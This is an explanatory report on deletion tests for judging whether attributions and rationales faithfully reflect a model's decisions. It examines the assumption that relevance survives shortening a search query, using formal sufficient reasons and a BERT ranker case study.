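# Deletion tests for explanations, and the assumption that relevance survives removing part of the input

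## What is a deletion test, and what is it meant to show?

A deletion test checks an explanation of which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The tester removes the parts the explanation identifies, runs the model again on what is left (the reduced input), and compares the two outputs. A large change is evidence for the explanation. If the output hardly changes, the explanation probably identifies the wrong parts. Researchers use deletion tests on text classifiers, image classifiers and search engines, partly because the tests require only running the model, not looking inside it.

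The explanations come in two forms. An attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by its importance to the output, and people often display the scores as a heat-map over the text or image. A rationale identifies a set of parts as important, without scoring them. An attribution can be turned into a rationale by keeping only its k highest-scoring parts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes this as the most common rule.

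### Faithful is not the same as convincing

Deletion tests are supposed to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer trying to find the misleading feature behind an error. They also discuss American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Some lenders now use opaque models, and researchers have proposed using attribution methods to generate the rejection notices, which would give applicants the wrong reasons if the attributions were unfaithful.

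Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which is different from faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge would see no reason to doubt it.

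Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot settle which explanations are faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to compare against. Human judgement therefore measures plausibility. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) likewise argues that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions.

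Human intuition about which parts of an image matter to a classifier can be wrong. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that if the tester compares a heat-map with a box that a person drew around a car, the heat-map scores lower for highlighting the road, even where the road led the model to answer "car". Missing features can also be evidence. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) observe in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that the missing strokes on the left of a handwritten 3 help to distinguish it from an 8. An outline of the digit would not show that.

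A deletion test can be used to check an explanation when there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input matter more, and erasing those parts as a stress test of that claim. The test doesn't rely on human opinion about the right explanation. Its drawback is that the tester observes the model on an altered input and has to infer what it did on the original.

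### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard measures for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, who built on earlier work. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets, among them film reviews, reports of medical trials and claims for fact-checking, in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x, and r for the rationale. Then:

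comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive with probability 0.7, and an explanation gives two phrases of praise as the rationale. Deleting those phrases lowers the probability to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Keeping only those phrases gives a probability of 0.65, so sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because the probability fell without the rationale, and low sufficiency is good because the rationale alone nearly reproduced the original probability.

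The calculation uses the probability of "positive" throughout, even though a two-way classifier would call the review negative at 0.4. Other tests use only the label. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) describes one that checks whether removing the most important word flips the label, and another that finds the smallest fraction of important words whose removal flips it.

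Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident when the rationale was removed, which is odd if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident when given the rationale alone than when given the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues recorded an average of −0.154 for one attribution method on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

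Papers differ on whether lower or higher sufficiency is better. This report uses the convention above, in which lower is better. *Alignment Rationale for Query-Document Relevance* (Kim, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) puts a minus sign in front, so the film review would score −0.05 and higher is better. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) sets negative drops to zero and subtracts the result from 1, which gives the review 0.95 before a further rescaling. A sufficiency of 0.95 is therefore very good in that paper but very bad under the convention used here.

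The choice of measure can also change which explanation ranks highest. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Chan and colleagues found a similar conflict in practice when they compared four attributions for one sentence from a film review. The attribution that ranked first on the fraction of words needed to flip the label ranked last on sufficiency.

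### From a single cut to a curve

A rationale has a definite size, but an attribution does not, so the tester has to decide how many of the top-scoring parts to remove. Work on images had already found a way to avoid fixing one number. Samek and colleagues extended an earlier method, which flipped single pixels in black-and-white images, to colour photographs. They ranked the regions of an image by importance and replaced them one at a time, most relevant first, recording the class score f after each step. Each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, and they stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve:

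AOPC = average over steps k = 0, …, L of [f(original image) − f(image after k removals)]

with a further average over all images. A steep early fall gives a large AOPC, which is good.

Removing almost any part of the input does some damage, so the test score means little without a comparison. Samek and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure with the regions in random order to get a random baseline, which is the score for removing randomly chosen parts of the same size. On one collection of scene photographs, a heat-map method based on the model's gradients did worse than random order. Good heat-maps also beat random order by less on cluttered scenes, where almost every region holds some evidence.

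Petsiuk and colleagues turned the procedure into two curves. For the deletion curve, the tester removes pixels in order of importance and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A small area under this curve is a good score, because it means the probability fell early. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) recounts an example from the original work in which hiding about 4% of the pixels changed the classification. For the insertion curve, the tester starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and adds the real pixels back, most important first, so a large area is good.

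The calculation is now available in ready-made software. Xplique's documentation page *Deletion* lists defaults of ten steps and a fill value of zero, with a warning that the number of steps and the maximum share of the input removed may change the score drastically.

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues applied the stepwise idea to text. They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged the drops, and reported random scores for comparison. On film reviews, the attribution method LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses around one input, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. The experiment also showed a difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Attention weights, which the network assigns to words as it processes them, matched the human-marked passages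 better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking agreement), but their comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129.

Researchers still routinely use these measures. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, apply ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency to hate-speech detectors in English and Portuguese, and report plausibility separately. Namazov and colleagues use rescaled versions on a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Their best-scoring method, MaRC, scored 0.78 on comprehensiveness and 0.61 on sufficiency, compared with 0.45 and 0.25 for random attribution. A legal expert then read MaRC's rationales for ten cases and judged that in seven they neither supported the finding of a violation nor sufficed to reach it. For a rival method, the same was true in nine cases. Many of the extracts were incomplete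 clauses and isolated dates.

These results are compatible. The classifier may depend on such fragments, in which case a faithful rationale should look bad to a lawyer. But the scores may also overstate how good the method is. MaRC searches for a rationale that is sufficient and comprehensive, so we would expect it to do well on tests of those same properties. Ten cases and one expert are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

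### Ways of taking a part out

A word or a pixel can go missing in several ways, and the tester has to choose one. The choice is the removal operator. The common ones are these:

- Cutting deletes the words and closes the gap.
- Masking puts a neutral placeholder where each word stood.
- Blanking sets pixels to a constant, such as black, grey or an average colour.
- Blurring smooths away fine detail and leaves coarse shapes and colours.
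- Noise replaces pixels with random values, as in the 2015 experiments on photographs.
- Inpainting fills the hole with an estimate from its surroundings, an option that *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) adopts to avoid visible artefacts.
- Substitution swaps the part for other real content, such as a different name.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose blanking for deletion and blurring for insertion. They found that a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring removes too little for a deletion test.

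### Search engines and their two-part inputs

A ranker is a model that scores how relevant a document is to a query. Kim and colleagues write the score as f(q, d), a number between 0 and 1 for query q and document d. The document counts as relevant, written R(q, d) = 1, if the score reaches a set threshold (0.5 in their experiments), and otherwise as non-relevant, written R(q, d) = 0.

The simplest deletion test of a ranker removes text from the document and leaves the query unchanged. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, uses this test as a quality filter. It keeps a query only if two separate rankers both score the document lower without the passage that should answer the query.

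Kim and colleagues use a measure they call necessity, which is related to comprehensiveness. They remove random samples of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the rationale, rather than removing all of it once, and subtract the ranker's average score after these removals from its original score. This penalises padding. If half the words in a rationale have no effect on the score, many of the samples will consist largely of those words, so removing them will barely lower the score and the necessity will be low.

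A ranker's input has two parts, the query and the document, so an explanation can also connect them. An alignment pairs a span of the query (a word or run of words) with the span of the document that supposedly answers it. For the query "Where is SIGIR 2022" (SIGIR is a research conference on search) and the document "SIGIR 2022 will be held in Madrid", a sensible alignment pairs "Where is" with "Madrid". The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) notes that alignments in older rankers can only be matches between identical terms. A neural ranker can in principle align different terms, such as a question word and a city.

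The tester has to shorten the query as well, to "Where is", to test that alignment by deletion, and then check whether the document still counts as relevant with and without "Madrid". Kim and colleagues found that their ranker rejected the document once they shortened the query, even with "Madrid" still in place.

As a search query, "Where is" is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. The model's response to it may have little to do with how it handled the full question. The same problem arises with images. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the tester adds pixels to a plain canvas and the visible region happens to be oval, the classifier may report a balloon with high probability. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for a related reason. Deletion starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion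 in that work starts from solid black.

Even when the reduced input is close to the original, a falling score can reflect the oddness of the reduced input as well as the loss of evidence. *PosIR* acknowledges that its own filter has this problem, since cutting a passage may make the surrounding text less coherent and so lower the score even when the ranker could have done without the passage.

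## What exactly do these tests assume about a reduced input?

When a tester shortens "Where is SIGIR 2022" to "Where is", the test works only if the ranker goes on accepting the document about Madrid. Kim and colleagues state this as a general expectation: a document that is relevant to a query should also be relevant to any span of that query. With q_t for the span, it reads:

if R(q, d) = 1, then R(q_t, d) = 1.

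The persistence assumption for ranking is that a document relevant to a query stays relevant when part of the query is removed. It depends on the idea that each span of the query corresponds to one requirement. A shorter query then has fewer requirements, and a document that met all the original ones must meet those that remain.

For classifiers in general the assumption needs an exception, because cutting text from a film review can remove the very words that made it positive. Let x be the input, S the set of parts that the tester keeps, x_S the reduced input, and E the evidence, meaning the parts on which the model based its label. Then:

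if S contains all of E, the model gives x_S the same label as x.

The ranking version follows if the evidence for relevance is in the document, because shortening only the query does not change that evidence.

Nobody knows what E is, however, and the explanation under test is only a proposal. A tester could define E as whatever parts change the label when removed, but that would make the assumption true by definition, and the test would show nothing about how the model handled the full input. If E means the parts the model used, the assumption is a factual claim about the model and can be false.

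### Rankers that satisfy the assumption and rankers that break it

Consider a strict checker, a toy ranker that accepts a document only if every span of the query has a match somewhere in the document. Whether a span has a match depends on that span and the document, and on nothing else in the query. The strict checker satisfies the persistence assumption, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If R(q, d) = 1, every span of q has a match in d.
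2. Every span of q_t is also a span of q, so it has a match in d, and R(q_t, d) = 1.

The word "every" matters here. Suppose another ranker also scores each span separately, but accepts the document if the average score is at least 0.5. If "SIGIR 2022" scores 0.9 and "Where is" scores 0.2, the average is 0.55 and the document counts as relevant. If the query is reduced to "Where is", the average falls to 0.2 and the ranker rejects the document. The ranker still works as designed on the short query, but the strong match is no longer there to raise the average.

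The strict checker is also a poor search engine. For "Where is SIGIR 2022" it would accept the sentence "The organisers of SIGIR 2022 met in Boston to choose a venue", which names the conference and a place. A good ranker has to connect the place with the conference, so how it treats "Where is" has to depend on the rest of the query.

A whole-question ranker infers from the complete query what the user wants to know, then checks whether the document supplies it. For "Where is SIGIR 2022", it looks for the location of a conference, which the Madrid document gives. The reduced query "Where is" names no event to locate. Kim and colleagues report that their own ranker, a neural network trained on real search queries, treats documents about how people use the expression "Where is?" as the relevant ones. That is a reasonable reading of an odd query, and under it the Madrid document should count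 as irrelevant.

The assumption can fail on ordinary queries too. A page on Barcelona restaurants fits the query "restaurants not in Madrid". Deleting "not" gives "restaurants in Madrid", which the page does not fit, so a flawless ranker would change its label. The formal statement covers only unbroken spans of the original query, and "restaurants in Madrid" is not one, but "in Madrid" is, and the page does not fit that either. Removing words from a query can therefore change its requirements instead of just removing some of them.

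### Three claims about the reduced input

It is easy to confuse three claims when interpreting a deletion test:

- The correct label stays the same on the reduced input.
- The model's label stays the same as long as its evidence is still there, which is the persistence assumption.
- Any change in the model's output is due to missing evidence.

The claim about correct labels has a history in information retrieval theory. In *Aboutness from a Commonsense Perspective*, Bruza, Song and Wong (2000) examined rules for when one piece of information is about another. Under one rule, right containment monotonicity, if A is about B and B contains C, then A is about C. If A is a document, B a query and C a span of that query, this is the ranking assumption applied to correct labels. Bruza and colleagues call the rule unsound, arguing that aboutness fades along a chain of increasingly broad terms.

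They also reject a weaker rule, simplification, by which a document about B and C together must be about at least one of them. They object that the combination may be what makes the document relevant. They give "surfing is about riding waves" as an example of a relation that involves a combination, and it is at least doubtful that surfing is about riding. The persistence assumption is stronger than simplification because it requires the document to be relevant to both parts.

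A model's label can persist when the correct label changes. A ranker that ignores the word "not" gives every page the same label for "restaurants in Madrid" and "restaurants not in Madrid". A deletion test that finds no effect of "not" is correct about this ranker, even though the ranker is bad. Conversely, a ranker might reject the Madrid document for "Where is SIGIR", without the year, even though most people would still call it relevant. Deletion tests measure faithfulness to the model, so they don't require the correct label to stay the same. The persistence assumption probably looks so natural because people judge it by their own sense of the correct label.

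The claim that only missing evidence can change the output is stronger than the persistence assumption, which is that a model keeps its label as long as all its evidence is present. A model can satisfy the persistence assumption and still lose some confidence because the input has become strange. When a deletion removes evidence and also makes the input strange, the tester can't use the persistence assumption to work out how much of the drop in confidence came from each.

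### Which test needs which claim

Sufficiency needs the persistence assumption, because the tester treats a large drop as a sign that the rationale left something out. Suppose a classifier trained on whole film reviews gives a probability of 0.5 to any input of two phrases. For the review that originally scored 0.7, every two-phrase rationale has a sufficiency of 0.2, including one that contains all the evidence. A sufficiency near zero is easier to interpret, because the model reproduced its output from the rationale alone. But it does not prove that the model relied on the rationale when it had the full review, and a model may keep its label even on a fragment that makes no sense to a reader.

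Comprehensiveness depends on the claim about causes. A change of label is no problem here, but it is a problem if the score would have fallen whichever phrases were removed. If removing any two phrases from the same review lowers the score by 0.15, because the classifier handles broken sentences poorly, then about half of the 0.3 drop from removing the two phrases of praise is not due to the praise. The persistence assumption could still be true of this classifier, since the review without two neutral phrases would score 0.55 and remain positive.

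A test that cuts both the query and the document needs both claims, one after the other. For an alignment of the query span q_t with the document span d_t, the two measures are, in the sign convention used here:

sufficiency = f(q_t, d) − f(q_t, d_t alone)

necessity = f(q_t, d) − f(q_t, d without d_t)

Kim and colleagues average the last term over samples of d_t, as with other necessity scores. Both measures start from f(q_t, d), the full document's score for the shortened query, whereas earlier measures started from the score for the original query. Both apply only if R(q_t, d) = 1, so the persistence assumption must hold before any of the document is removed. The claim about causes must then hold when part of the document is removed.

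Suppose the condition fails, and the Madrid document scores 0.02 for "Where is". Removing "Madrid" might lower this to 0.01, a necessity of 0.01, which would normally mean that "Madrid" hardly matters. The yes-or-no version of the test would pass the alignment instead, because the score without d_t is below the threshold of 0.5. But removing "held" or any other word would also pass, because the score was below the threshold from the start. The yes-or-no version of sufficiency requires d_t alone to score at least 0.5, so even a good alignment will usually fail. All of these results come from the ranker's rejection of the shortened query, which happened often with the real ranker in the experiments, and not from the quality of the alignment.

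### When the evidence is there twice

A different problem arises when a document answers the query twice. For example, a document might consist of the sentences "SIGIR 2022 will be held in Madrid" and "Madrid hosts SIGIR 2022 in July", and the ranker might give it a score of 0.9. If either sentence is removed, the other still answers the query, so the score stays at 0.9. Each sentence therefore has a comprehensiveness of zero, the same as an irrelevant sentence. Each also has a perfect sufficiency of zero, because it keeps the score at 0.9 on its own.

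The persistence assumption is true throughout this example. The tester wrongly assumes its converse, that the output must change once the model loses evidence it used. More deletions would not fix this. One ranker might stop reading at the first answer it finds, and another might read both sentences and take the higher score. They give the same output for every input, so no deletion test can tell them apart, although only one of them used the second sentence.

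Shanklin and colleagues point out that a rationale can be read as a claim that the prediction depends on these parts or as a claim that these parts are enough to support it. When several sentences give the same evidence, any one of them is enough to support the prediction, but the prediction does not depend on it. This is one way for comprehensiveness and sufficiency to disagree. The same issue affects the passages that people marked in ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues note that these were generally enough to justify the answer but did not always include all the evidence, so they paid for a further, exhaustive round of marking for some datasets.

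The strict definition of necessity in Kim and colleagues cannot be met here. It requires the document to become non-relevant after the removal of any non-empty piece of the rationale. Whether the rationale contains one or both of the sentences, the tester can remove just one, and the other keeps the document relevant. So even a rationale that lists exactly the evidence the ranker used fails the test.

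Research on formal explanations, which come with a logical guarantee, describes the general pattern. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports a duality: every smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction shares at least one feature with every smallest set that can change it. In the example, either sentence alone guarantees relevance, so a set that changes the label has to include both. Two features can therefore each be irrelevant alone but critical together, which is why *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) warns against checking features one at a time and then discarding all those that seemed irrelevant.

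### Every way of filling the gap

A deletion test tries one replacement for the missing parts, such as a blank. Formal explainability uses a stricter standard. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of an input's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the other characteristics are.

One of their examples is a college admissions classifier that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and meets at least one of three conditions: a previous application, a high grade average, or work experience. An applicant, Greg, passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but does not have high grades. His admission has two sufficient reasons: the exam together with the earlier application, and the exam together with the work experience. The exam appears in both, which makes it a necessary characteristic.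 If Greg had failed it and nothing else had changed, the classifier would have rejected him.

Suppose an explanation gives "passed the exam" as the whole rationale. To test it by deletion, the tester has to give the other three features some value. A natural choice is zero, meaning "no". For the feature "first-time applicant", "no" means that Greg has applied before, so the classifier admits him and the rationale passes. If the tester had instead filled in "first-time applicant, no high grades, no work experience", the classifier would have rejected him and the rationale would have failed.

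Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three standards that give different verdicts on this rationale:

- A baseline sufficient reason preserves the label when the missing features take one chosen set of values. "Passed the exam" meets this standard if the values are all "no".
- A probabilistic sufficient reason preserves the label with at least a chosen probability when the missing values come from a given distribution. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, and the classifier rejects Greg on only one of them. If all eight are equally likely, the rationale meets a requirement of 80% but misses one of 90%.
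- A robust sufficient reason preserves the label for every set of values in some range. "Passed the exam" does not.

The usual sufficiency test is close to the baseline standard, except that it measures a change in score instead of checking the label. Its result therefore applies only to the method used to fill in the removed part. Getting the same label with that method does not establish robust sufficiency, but a different label refutes it if the filled-in input is one that should count.

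The logic is reversed for comprehensiveness. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of features for which some change of values alters the prediction. One successful deletion is enough to show that such a change exists, but a failed deletion proves little, because another replacement might have worked. In an example from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a classifier rejects an applicant with a medium grade average and a failed essay. It still rejects the applicant if these are changed to a low average and a passed essay, but on different grounds.

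Removing more of the input can even bring the original label back. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs "yes" if Z is true and X and Y are either both true or both false. If all three start out true, changing X alone gives "no". Changing Y as well gives "yes" again, now because X and Y are both false. A tester who looked only at the input with both changes would conclude that X and Y did not matter.

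For a monotonic classifier, in which raising a feature never lowers the class, one or two checks can show whether some of the features guarantee the prediction. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) uses the example of a student's final grade computed from several marks. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that one can test whether some of the marks guarantee the grade by setting all the others to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the grade is the same both times, every combination in between gives that grade too. For a student with the top grade, checking the lowest values is enough, so replacing the missing marks with zeros happens to be the right test. Word deletion has no such guarantee, because removing a word can make a document either more or less relevant, as the negation example shows.

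The possible ways of filling the gap also matter. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) leaves out combinations that cannot occur. If no first-time applicant could lack both high grades and work experience, the one combination that leads to Greg's rejection would disappear, and passing the exam would be a sufficient reason by itself. The possible completions of a search query are much harder to specify. "Where is" could continue with "SIGIR 2022", but also with "the nearest chemist", for which the Madrid document is useless. So "Where is" and "Madrid" together are not a sufficient reason for relevance, even if the ranker matches one to the other. An alignment is a weaker claim than a sufficient reason, so a test of alignments should not require the label to stay the same for every possible query.

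### What guarantees cost

Guarantees of this kind are hard to compute for neural networks. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest baseline sufficient reason is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The robust version belongs to a class of problems generally expected to be even harder. In that version, even checking a single candidate requires a proof about every input in the range.

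The standard procedure, reviewed in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), starts with all the features, which are trivially sufficient, and removes them one at a time as long as a verification program can prove that the label holds. This avoids a search for the smallest set and leaves no superfluous features, but Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, note that the result can depend strongly on the order in which the procedure tries the features, and that a smaller set may exist.

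Finding the smallest set is feasible for neural additive models, which compute a separate contribution from each feature and add them up. For these models, the number of proofs grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues show that the general difficulty returns once features interact, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of them. Similarly, the effect of a cut on the toy rankers is easy to predict when each part has a separate effect, and hard when the effect of "Where is" depends on the words after it.

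To recover some efficiency, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the label must hold even if the same missing feature could take a different value in each interaction. This rules out some sufficient explanations, but any that pass are guaranteed to be sufficient. Their methods, which also cover models with few overlapping interactions, produced much smaller explanations than earlier algorithms on nine benchmarks. Boumazouza and colleagues calculate a limit on the combined effect of many features, so that they can safely discard a whole batch at once. They produced what they describe as the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a common kind of image classifier, using the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs.

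These guarantees usually cover only small changes to the missing features, such as a slight shift in each pixel's brightness. Boumazouza and colleagues mention that on complex tasks the range a proof can cover may be tiny, even for networks trained to be robust. Blacking out a region is a far larger change and normally falls outside that range, so an explanation can have a proof of robust sufficiency and still fail a deletion test.

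### Stability when parts come back

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, study a guarantee closer to a deletion test. They keep the parts an explanation selects, mask the rest, and then restore some of the masked parts. An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if restoring any r or fewer masked parts leaves the label unchanged. Soft stability is the share of such restorations that leave the label unchanged.

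In one of their examples, an image classifier labels a full photograph "loggerhead sea turtle". They divided each image into 196 patches and kept a quarter of the patches as the explanation. The classifier still gave the same label on those patches alone, so the explanation would pass a label-based sufficiency test. Adding three more patches from the photograph changed the label to "coral reef".

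If a classifier keeps its original label on the selected patches but changes it on a larger set that includes them, the explanation and the persistence assumption cannot both be right. If the selected patches contained all the evidence, so did the larger set, and the label should have held. If the explanation left out some of the evidence, the classifier gave its original answer without it, and passing the sufficiency test was misleading.

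Checking every possible restoration takes too long, so Jin and colleagues test a random sample. The number of trials depends on the precision and confidence required, not on the size of the image. By their formula, 150 trials are enough to estimate an explanation's soft stability to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. If the label stays the same in all of 22 trials, they can conclude with 90% confidence that at most a tenth of the restorations would change it. This is weaker than proving hard stability, because rare exceptions may remain.

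On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, gave the most stable explanations, and every method did better than random selection. On a language model that classified tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart. Averaging a model's predictions over randomly masked copies of the input generally made the label more stable. The guarantee then applies to the averaged model, which may be less accurate than the original.

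Soft and hard stability both compare the label after a restoration with the label on the explanation alone, not with the label on the full input. If the classifier had labeled the selected patches "coral reef" and kept that label whichever other patches were restored, the explanation would have counted as perfectly stable. A stability score therefore supports an explanation only if the tester has also checked that the selected parts give the original label.

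## How does a search ranker break the assumption?

Kim and colleagues wanted to find which part of a query each important part of a document answers. Most explanation methods for rankers only score the document's words. For the query "Where is SIGIR 2022", they might show that "Madrid" mattered, but not whether it mattered because of "Where is" or "SIGIR 2022". Kim and colleagues looked for the alignment between query and document that best describes what the ranker did, which may differ from the one a person would call correct. They also wanted a test that needs only inputs and outputs, so that it would work on any ranker.

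Such a test has to shorten the query, and they suspected from the start that this would cause problems. They asked how often it does, whether those problems make the test useless, and whether they can be fixed.

### The ranker and the test cases

The ranker was a neural network based on BERT, a language model from Google. It took the query and the document together as one text and returned a probability that the document was relevant. Kim and colleagues trained it on MS MARCO, a large dataset built from real Bing search queries. On a standard benchmark it scored 0.625 on NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results and has a maximum of 1. Similar models had scored about the same, so the problems below don't come from an unusually bad ranker.

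The test cases come from 50 queries and documents that the ranker judged relevant to them. They use only the sentences from these documents that the ranker also judged relevant on their own. Each case combines a query, a sentence and the part of the query that an alignment has to explain. In the main experiment this part was always a single word, which gave 3,176 cases.

The experiment compared two alignments in each case. The exact-match alignment consists of the words in the sentence that overlap with the chosen query word. The random alignment consists of the same number of tokens, chosen at random. Exact matches should be better on average, though not every time, so a good test should usually rate them higher.

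### Why "Where is" turns into a different search

The BERT ranker treats "Where is" on its own as a search for pages about the phrase rather than a request for a place. *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation*, a later paper by the same team (Kim, Rahimi and Allan, 2024), has a second example. A document that gives the venue of the ACL conference is relevant to "ACL location" but not to "location", because someone who searches for that one word probably wants to know what it means. The team argues that removing words from a query can change its meaning more than removing words does in other language tasks. Length must be part of the reason, since two words are half of a four-word query but a tiny fraction of a film review.

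The loss of "SIGIR 2022" is a better explanation for the rejection of the Madrid document than the broken grammar of the shortened query. Rau and Kamps (2022), in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, tested how much a BERT ranker depends on word order by shuffling the words of both the queries and the passages, which destroys the grammar but keeps every word. NDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 68.95 to 51.78, still above the 47.96 of BM25, a classic formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. After training on shuffled text, the ranker recovered to 66.71. These numbers measure the order of the results, not whether each document stays above a threshold, so the comparison is loose. Still, a ranker that works this well on scrambled text is unlikely to reject the Madrid document just because "Where is" is not a sentence.

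Query words may also have a special role inside these networks. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) traced how information flows through three rankers of this type. For most of the network's layers, information passes between query and document in both directions. Information about relevance then collects in the positions of the query words, and only the last few layers pass it on to the position from which the ranker computes its score. The three models did not all work exactly alike. But if this picture is broadly right, deleting query words also removes some of the positions where the network collects information about relevance, including the relevance of the words that remain.

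### Swapping words instead of deleting them

The deletion measures score the shortened query q_t against the aligned span d_t alone (sufficiency) or against the document without it (necessity). To avoid the odd query, Kim and colleagues replace the rest of the query with other words, w, instead of deleting it. In their example, "SIGIR 2022" becomes "CIKM 2022", the name of another research conference, so the ranker gets the query "Where is CIKM 2022". The Madrid document doesn't mention CIKM and would fail for that reason alone, so they add "CIKM 2022" to the document as well. That takes care of the new part of the query, and the score should now depend on whether the document answers "Where is". In the sign convention used here, the measures are:

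substitution sufficiency = f(q_t + w, d + w) − f(q_t + w, d_t + w)

substitution necessity = f(q_t + w, d + w) − f(q_t + w, d without part of d_t, + w)

The yes-or-no versions again use the threshold of 0.5. For necessity, it is enough if one substitute w brings the score below the threshold.

Ideal substitutes, such as "CIKM 2022", would have the same grammatical role as the words they replace and a similar meaning. The experiments used a much cruder method. Kim and colleagues collected every run of one to four words in the document collection and kept a run only if a document consisting of nothing else would not count as relevant to the new query. If "CIKM 2022" alone were enough to satisfy "Where is CIKM 2022", every alignment would pass the sufficiency test. When no substitute met the condition, the alignment got the lowest possible score.

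Many of the resulting queries must have been strange too. The words "of the annual", for example, would produce "Where is of the annual". For that query, the ranker would probably reject a document containing only "of the annual", so the condition does not filter out nonsense. Kim and colleagues still found these crude substitutes more reliable than deletion.

### One case with invented scores

Suppose the ranker gives the Madrid sentence a score of 0.95 for "Where is SIGIR 2022". Two explanations disagree about which word answers "Where is". One gives "Madrid" and the other gives "held". All the scores in this table are invented:

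| Text from the document | Query "Where is" | Query "Where is CIKM 2022", with "CIKM 2022" added to the document |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| "Madrid" only | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| "held" only | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sentence without "Madrid" | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Sentence without "held" | 0.02 | 0.75 |

Under deletion, both explanations pass necessity and fail sufficiency, because every score for "Where is" is below 0.5.

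The continuous measures go wrong in a different way. "Madrid" and "held" each have a sufficiency of 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. Lower is better, so both look almost perfect, even though both fail the yes-or-no version of the same test. Necessity is 0.01 for "Madrid" and 0 for "held", which is the right order, but most testers would treat the difference as noise.

Substitution distinguishes the two explanations. "Madrid" passes both tests, with a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 and a necessity of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. "Held" fails both, with a sufficiency of 0.70 and a necessity of 0.05.

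### The effect on averages

Researchers usually report the average of a test over many cases, and the average can hide this failure. Imagine 1,000 cases, in 700 of which the ranker rejects the document as soon as the tester shortens the query. Every alignment passes necessity in those 700. In the other 300, where the test works properly, suppose that good alignments pass 80% of the time and random ones 10%. The pass rates are then:

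good alignments: (700 + 240) / 1,000 = 0.94

random alignments: (700 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.73

A method that scored 0.94 would look excellent to anyone who did not also test random alignments. Only 30% of the cases contribute to the difference between the method and random alignments, so the real difference of 70 percentage points shrinks to 21.

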